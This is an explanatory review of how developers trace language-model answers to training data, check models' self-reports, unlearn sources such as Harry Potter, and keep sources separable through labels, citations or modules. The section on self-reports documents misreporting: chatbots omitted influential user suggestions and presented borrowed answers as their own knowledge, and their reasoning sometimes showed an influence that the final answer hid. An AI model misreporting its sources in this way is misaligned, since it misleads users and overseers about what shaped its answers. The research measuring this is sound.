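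The researchers then tested whether three influence methods could find the removed sentences. On the traceable facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, or 35% for a model trained on a different corpus. For one method, K-FAC, about 19% of the top ten mentioned both parts and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the method rescales all gradients to the same length. Grammar was sometimes easier to trace. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the same construction.

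These models were small, each condition had one training run, and a text can mention both parts of a fact without stating it. Still, the results agree with those of Chang and colleagues in a setting where the researchers had verified that the removed text mattered.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts to find out why the methods fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions. Each function always returns the same value, which the model could only have learned from these documents. They varied how many documents stated each fact. For a fact with N documents, they measured how many of these a method ranked in its top N.

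*TRAK* (2023) introduced an influence method of the same name. When each fact had one right document, TRAK found about 90% of them. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, while EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that resembled the question but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

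Repetition is also a problem in principle, because removing one of 50 equivalent documents would hardly change the answer. But irrelevant documents should still rank lower, so repetition doesn't explain these failures. Yu and colleagues traced them to two causes. First, the evidence is usually in a few tokens, and averaging over a whole document hides it. Second, the usual loss scales the gradient at each token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right token, so a key token that the model has learned well hardly counts.

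The researchers removed this factor by using the loss −log(p / (1 − p)) and scored each document by its ten strongest tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a simple comparison of gradients went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. Across six methods, the two changes together raised the average by 35 to 72 percentage points.

They also tested the new loss by retraining, using an older benchmark of facts that a model learned from Wikipedia abstracts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the new loss. The largest drop was 46%, using EK-FAC with both changes. Retraining gives stronger evidence than finding documents that mention the fact, but this test used fine-tuning, where the relevant data is much smaller than in full training.

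Estimates that take less compute are rough when compared directly with retraining. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times to check how well each method predicted the results. The predictions from MAGIC, which calculates backwards through the entire training run, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the retraining results. The correlation was 0.39 for SOURCE, which uses a few saved stages of training, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar.

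### Data, computation and closed models

| Method | Access to the model | Access to training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | The answer only | All of it | A sorted index, on 40 terabytes of disks for 4.6 trillion tokens |
| TrackStar | Final weights | Every document to be scored | One stored gradient per document, 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens |
| EK-FAC | Final weights | Every document to be scored | Estimating the curvature, then a gradient for each document |
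| SOURCE | Several saved stages of training | Every document to be scored | A curvature estimate at each stage |
| MAGIC | Control of the training run | All data used in the run | Training the model, then calculating backwards through the run |

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) avoid computing a gradient for each document. They train one copy of the model slightly towards a generated text and another slightly away from it, then look for the training documents whose loss differs most between the copies. When they retrained a small model without the top documents, its loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed the documents chosen by three other methods. They tried this on only four texts, and each new answer requires running both copies over the training data again.

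Measuring one document's true effect takes even more work. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compares pretraining runs that were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one of them received a 194-token passage in one of the 256 rows of its batch. Apart from the passage, the runs have to match bit for bit, or random differences could hide its effect. Testing each further passage would require another run.

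Outsiders can't use any of the methods in the table on Grok, Claude or ChatGPT, because they have neither the weights nor the training data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried training a substitute model and tracing its answers instead. This worked reasonably well if the substitute had the same type of architecture as the target, even at a different size. It failed with a different type of architecture, even when the substitute also learned from the target's outputs. All these tests assumed access to the full training data, which outsiders usually don't have.

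With public weights, a newspaper could compute influence scores for its own articles on a model such as Llama. But the formula gives an article the same score whether or not it was in the training data, so a high score would show only that the article supports the answer. xAI could run these methods on Grok, but outsiders would have to trust its report. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts inferring a source afterwards, as these methods do, with using markers that developers add in advance, such as document identifiers in the training data.

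### Asking the model what it used

A user of a closed chatbot can still ask it what an answer relied on. If the question is about information in the prompt, researchers can check the chatbot's reply by removing that information and running the prompt again. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Did the Model Use That?* with 1,708 questions that each included a user's suggested answer. The models had to end each response with a line naming any supplied information their answer depended on, or "none".

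The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in four attempts without it. If the model gave that answer in at least three of the four attempts without the suggestion, they counted the suggestion as not influential and treated crediting it as an error. They also counted suggestions that the model didn't follow as not influential.

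| Model | Credited the suggestion when influential | Credited it when not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Suggestions changed answers fairly rarely, 126 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 270 times for GPT-5.5. But when a suggestion changed an answer, most models didn't mention its influence. GPT-5 mini often mentioned suggestions, but it did so almost as often when they made no difference, so users could learn very little from its statements about whether a suggestion had changed the answer.

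How often a model credits one kind of information doesn't predict how often it credits another. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers, but 92% of the influential answer keys in the system prompt. GPT-5 never credited an influential answer key, though there were only eight such cases.

Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller open models on their own responses. They kept each model's reasoning and answer and corrected only the final line, using the results of the removal test. They scored the models on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions they credited and the share of other suggestions they did not credit. On the main test set, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49, about what guessing would get (0.50), to 0.86. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, where a user can't tell whether the model would have given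 the same answer anyway, it rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

Training the same model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning worked less well. The model scored 0.74 on its reasoning, but its score on the final line stayed at 0.50. A developer who reads the reasoning might therefore see an influence that the user never learns about.

The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of information. Qwen3-8B learned from examples with user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI. It also got better at crediting claims of expertise, which were not in its training, but hardly improved on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered its score for crediting tool results from 0.72 to 0.53. Even after the full training, about one in six of its statements was wrong. In 32 of the 50 omissions the researchers examined, the model presented a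 borrowed answer as its own knowledge.

A model can get better at reporting what influenced its answers without observing its own computation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) showed models their own earlier responses and asked whether removing a hint would have changed the answer. After training, the models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the same transcripts. They may just have learned what answers influenced by a hint tend to look like.

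For documents in the prompt, an operator can skip the model's report and run the removal test directly. As with repeated training documents, the test can miss influential sources when they overlap. If two retrieved articles give the same price, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither counts as influential. The operator would need to remove both to detect their influence.

No such test is practical for the weights. If a chatbot reports that it relied on "none" of the supplied information, its answer still came from training documents the user can't identify. If the user asked Grok whether it learned a claim from Rolling Stone, it would give a plausible reply that the user couldn't check.

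## Removing a source or keeping it separate during training

A developer may trace an answer to one newspaper's articles, or the newspaper may demand that the developer remove them. By then the model has already learned from the articles, so the developer can try to undo that learning or train the next model so that the source is easier to leave out.

### What removal has to achieve

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict goal of matching a model retrained without the unwanted documents, which researchers call the forget set. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so retraining could produce many slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. For any property that a model might have,

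P(unlearned model has it) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model has it) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. For example, if ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and 20% of retrained models would give a certain answer, at most about 23% of unlearned models may give it.

Many tests only check whether the model has stopped giving the original answer. A model that refuses every question about the newspaper would pass, even though a model retrained without it would answer many of those questions from other sources. TOFU, a test built on invented authors, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies used TOFU without this comparison.

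Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers usually fine-tune a model on invented documents instead. They can then cheaply repeat the fine-tuning with some of the documents left out. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice for models that handle both images and text, because knowledge from fine-tuning may not behave like knowledge from the original training.

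### How unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. If L is the model's loss on the unwanted text and η is a step size, each step is

θ becomes θ + η∇L

so the text becomes less likely. As in ordinary training, the push is weak for tokens that the model predicts with confidence, so it starts out weak for memorised text and gets stronger as that text becomes less likely. The loss also has no upper limit, so nothing stops the process before it damages the rest of the model. Developers usually add a second loss that preserves the model's predictions on other text. A variant called negative preference optimisation (NPO) also weakens the push once the text is much less likely than it was in the original model.

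Another approach, RMU, pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction and keeps those for other text close to their original values. Later layers then have little useful information about the unwanted text, so the model's answers about it are unreliable. A model retrained without that text might instead give a sensible answer based on other documents.

A developer can also train the model on replacement answers, as in the best-known early attempt at unlearning.

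### The attempt to remove Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove knowledge of J.K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels from Llama 2 7B. They found that gradient ascent, which penalises the model for predicting the novels' text, was unsuitable. Penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". Where the model might predict either "Ron" or "Hermione" as the name of Harry's friend, penalising "Ron" makes it predict "Hermione" instead.

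They instead estimated what a model that had never seen the books would write. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, then looked for words that this copy favoured more than the original did:

generic score = original score − 5 × max(0, copy's score − original score)

Suppose that after "he saw", the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "the" a score of 7, and the copy raises "Ron" to 11 but leaves "the" at 7. The generic score of "Ron" is 5, which is below the 7 for "the", so "the" becomes the replacement answer.

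This didn't work when the original model was already almost certain of a name, because further training hardly changed the name's score. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions from the books with neutral substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the substituted text and combined its predictions with the formula above. They then trained the model to produce the resulting predictions when given the original text.

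The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training. A score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on seven general tests fell by at most 0.026. Some knowledge remained, as the model still supplied "Mudblood" as the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply, argues that removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported.

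The model also forgot too much. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists answers in which it denied that Rowling wrote the series and that a series called "Harry Potter" existed. A model trained on newspapers and Wikipedia but not the novels would know both facts. The model may have forgotten them partly because Eldan and Russinovich also trained it on about a million tokens of made-up discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about the books. They acknowledge that their method may erase what the model learned from Wikipedia, and suggest training it on such material again.

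### Removing a document or removing a fact

Removing a document from a model should leave every fact that other documents support. This differs from removing a fact, which means removing it no matter which documents state it. For example, if a newspaper and Wikipedia both report an earthquake in Tokyo, removing the newspaper's article should remove its wording and any details found only there, but not the fact that the earthquake happened.

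*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning methods can make this distinction. The researchers wrote five documents about 120 invented professors. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 who appear in no other. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents and then tried to remove one. The table shows how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

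| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

None of the nine versions tested came close to matching the retrained model. They all kept too much of the information found only in the removed document and lost much of what other documents also stated. Most reduced word-for-word copying, so a publisher that checks only for copied sentences could wrongly conclude that its article is gone.

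Some of the damage comes from the test's design. The researchers stopped each method only when its score on facts from the other documents fell below 70, so every method was bound to lose some of those facts. They also used the same learning rate for every method, which Chew and colleagues consider unfair to some of them. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the finding that they all failed.

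Testing a model with questions about facts can also miss a document's wider influence. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that learned mathematics from a dataset of unauthorised worked solutions. The model might no longer answer the questions in that dataset but still use the skill it gained from the solutions. Similarly, a newspaper may influence how a model frames a subject, even if the model repeats none of the newspaper's claims.

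### Indirect questions and relearning

A model can stop answering direct questions about a subject and still use what it learned. *ShadowBench* (2026) compares direct questions, which name the subject, with indirect ones, which rely on associations. It also uses control questions to check what the model should have kept. Before unlearning, both models in the table answered all the indirect and control questions correctly.

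| Model and method | Indirect questions still correct | Control questions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 64.9% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 35.0% | 36.5% |

In Qwen, NPO cut the overlap with the original answers to direct questions by almost two-thirds, but the model still answered most of the indirect questions correctly. Llama seems to have forgotten more, but it also stopped answering nearly as many of the control questions correctly. With NPO, Llama's two losses differ by only 1.5 points, so hardly any of the forgetting was selective.

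Supposedly removed knowledge also often returns. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning, or just storing the weights with less precision, brought it back. This suggests that the methods had suppressed the knowledge without removing it, much like the edits that a single mask could reverse. Because developers regularly fine-tune their models, one successful test right after removal is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that tests of the model alone can't establish removal from a whole system, where the material may return through stored memories, search tools or later updates.

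### Editing and unlearning compared

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method, on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They arranged facts about biology, economics, history and physics in a hierarchy from broad topics to specific details, changed facts at each level, and tested the models on related facts.

In tests with open-ended answers, editing changed related facts by mistake in 35% of cases, compared with 15% for unlearning. Editing also produced more contradictions (30% against 12%), but unlearning more often left the old knowledge in place (35% against 20%). Unlearning 1,000 examples took about 0.2 hours, while editing them took 6 hours. Facts about history were the hardest to change with either method.

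The paper contradicts itself on where editing spreads most, naming broad topics in one place and specific details in another. Many of its accuracy figures are also low. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, editing scored 25% and unlearning 16.7% on four-choice questions, where guessing would average 25%.

In this study, ReLearn was trained to give new facts in place of old ones, so the study compares two ways of overwriting a fact. Its main limitation for someone who wants to remove a source is that it doesn't test whether either method can remove a document's influence.

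### Filtering the data before training

The simplest way to keep a publisher's documents out of the weights is to delete them before training begins. A developer can filter by web address or train a classifier to recognise unwanted text. This excludes every document the filter catches, but the publisher's claims can still enter the training data through other sites or through text generated by an older model.

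Filtering documents out of the training data takes little computing power compared with training, but the model loses whatever was useful in them. A developer can add an omitted publisher later by training the model further, but excluding one that the model has already learned from takes a new training run, which for Llama 2 7B would mean another 184,000 processor-hours.

### Labelling text by its origin

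A developer can keep all the sources and mark where each text came from. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on 140 gigabytes of text, putting a label such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Reviews" in front of every passage. Many web pages also began with their address. The model learned the probability of each token given the earlier tokens and the label c:

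p(text | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

When a user supplies a source label, the model writes text that resembles that source. It continues "A knife" as a product review after the label "Reviews" and as a frightening story after "Horror". When the researchers made up a CNN web address dated September 2007, the model wrote a news report about George W. Bush meeting Prime Minister Tony Blair, who had left office that June. A label can make a model imitate a news outlet without making it report what the outlet published.

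The labels can also be used in reverse, to rank the sources that a text most resembles:

p(c | text) ∝ p(text | c) × p(c)

Suppose a sentence is three times as likely under label A as under label B. If both labels have equal weight, A gets a probability of 75%. If they are weighted by the amount of training text and B has ten times as much, A gets 23%. Keskar and colleagues chose equal weights because large sources otherwise dominated. The resulting ranking of labels is fragile. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie", for example, moved a forum for unpopular opinions from third place to first and brought in a conspiracy forum. The researchers warn that the ranking doesn't measure whether a statement is true.

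The labels add very little text, about one token for each passage of 256 or 512 tokens, but the developer must know each text's origin before training. The labels also can't block a source, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. A model given the "Wikipedia" label can still use facts it learned from Reddit.

### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

Labelling each document, rather than each broad source, could let a model name the document behind an answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They created 100,000 documents about fictitious people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They first trained the model on the documents with their identifiers. They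 then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the identifier, and tested it on the other half.

Citation accuracy depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end, the model rarely cited the right document for a single fact. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those answers, so both the answer and the citation were correct for about 42% of questions.

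Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A compromise was to place each identifier once, at the end, and train the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This harmed ordinary text prediction less but made answers longer. Both versions needed several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order.

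Huang, Chen and colleagues later trained models on tasks that link a document's content to its identifier in both directions (*Cite Pretrain*, 2025). This improved the precision and recall of citations by up to 32 points compared with only including the identifiers in the text, and results kept improving with more training examples.

An operator could withhold answers that cite an unwanted publisher. This would miss some answers that the model learned from that publisher but wrongly credited to another source. A model could also truthfully cite Wikipedia for a fact it had learned from both Wikipedia and the unwanted publisher. This second problem did not arise for Khalifa and colleagues, who put each fact in exactly one document.

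### Training a separate module for each source

In an ordinary model, every document can change every weight. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by storing what the model learns from each source in separate weights. It starts with a model trained on public text. The owner of another collection then adds a new MLP module next to the public one in each block. The owner trains the new modules on that collection, without having to share the documents, while the public modules and the attention layers stay frozen.

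The finished model combines the modules. For each token, a router scores every module M against the current vector x, selects the k best and adds up their outputs:

MLP(x) = sum over the selected modules of (weight of M) × M(x)

Suppose the router selects two modules and turns their scores into weights with softmax. If the news module scores 2, the public module 1 and the code module 0, the output is 73% news and 27% public. If the developer deletes the news module, the output becomes 73% public and 27% code, without further training.

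Each row of the router belongs to one module, and the module's owner trains the two together. Deleting a module and its row removes everything the model learned from that collection, because no other weights changed in response to it. An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly because it adjusts all the router's rows together, using public documents chosen for their resemblance to the private ones. A strict guarantee requires skipping this step or repeating it after deleting a module.

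The design was tested with seven collections, including news, creative writing, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. Across 31 sets of tests, the combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41% in relative terms. It also did better than a standard model of similar design trained on the combined data, using the same amount of computing.

FlexOlmo's main drawback is its size, because every collection adds a module. The largest version had 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active for each token. But with ordinary training, offering every combination of seven sources would take 128 separate models. The developer also has to decide in advance which documents belong together. FlexOlmo has one module for all news, so removing a single newspaper would mean retraining that module. Removing a module leaves facts that also appear in the public text or another module, which is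 the right result when the goal is to remove a document.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

The methods so far require a person to choose the sources. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn from its training data which of two sources is reliable. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave different descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained a description without a source, which agreed with one of the outlets. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-3 had to describe the other 20.

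GPT-3 gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all of the first 40, 92% when it had been right about 75% of them, and 60% when the outlets were equally reliable. The model only had to recall a description. Early tests of whether it would also act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model later learns from it. They used random strings both as tags for sources and as code names for famous people. In the first stage of training, statements with one tag, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and statements with the other tag did not. The second stage contained only new statements, and although these were all equally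 consistent with the test answers, the model learned more from those with the reliable tag.

The effect was small but appeared in several model families. It first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement fitted the other evidence. When asked directly whom a code name stood for, however, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that models learn to trust good sources, and the researchers can't account for it.

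Both experiments used small artificial datasets, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues call for tests on the kind of data that real language models learn from. In both, "reliable" means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training data. A network of sites that repeat one another's false claims could therefore look more reliable than an accurate newspaper that contradicts them.

### Choosing among the options

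| Option | What it guarantees | Main cost | When the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Nothing that current tests can confirm for a large model | Lost knowledge that other documents support | After training |
| Filtering | No training on the documents that the filter catches | Useful text lost, and a new training run to exclude more | Before training |
| Origin labels | Nothing, since all sources share the same weights | Recording where each text came from | Before training |
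| Document identifiers | Nothing, since citations can be wrong | Up to 80% more text, plus reordered copies | Before training on the documents |
| Separate modules | Removal of everything learned from a module's documents | A larger model | Before training on the documents |
| Learned trust | Nothing | Data that shows which source is reliable | Before or during training |

Filtering is better when the developer never wants to use a publisher's material, because it needs no change to the model's design. Separate modules are better when permission may expire or customers want different sources. If a publisher complains after an ordinary training run, the developer can only retrain without its material, which is expensive, or try unlearning, which may leave the material in the weights.
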